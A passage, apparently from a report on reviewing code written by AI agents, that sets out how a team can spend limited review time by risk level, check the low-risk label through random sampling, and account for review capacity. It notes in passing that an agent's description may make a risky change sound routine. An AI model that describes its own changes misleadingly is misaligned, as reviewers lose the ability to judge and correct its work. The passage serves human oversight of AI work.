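| Random sample of low-risk changes | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Other low-risk changes | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 40 | | 240 |

The 24 unread changes, such as those to internal reports and page text, would merge after automatic checks alone. The team would spend half of its time, instead of a tenth, on the four riskiest changes.

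Risk depends on how much harm a fault could do, whether someone can undo that harm, and how long the fault could go unnoticed. A broken page layout is visible within minutes, while an invented surcharge may last for months, so a one-line change to a price can deserve more review time than a 300-line change to a page. Changes that took the agent many commits also deserve extra time because they more often needed a fix after merging. The files a change touches should set its minimum risk level, since an agent's description may make a risky change sound routine.

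The random sample tests whether the low-risk label is accurate. After 30 working days, the team will have read 60 of these changes closely. If none contained a serious fault, the true rate is probably below 5%. But at 5%, the 24 changes left unread each day would still include more than one faulty change on average, so a clean sample does not prove that they are safe. A single serious fault in the sample would be a good reason to move that type of change to a higher level.

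Sorting changes by risk works only if the team has time to review all the risky ones. If ten of the 40 changes affected prices or payments, reviewing them would take 300 minutes, but the team would have only 240. It would then have to find more reviewers or have its agents write less of that code.
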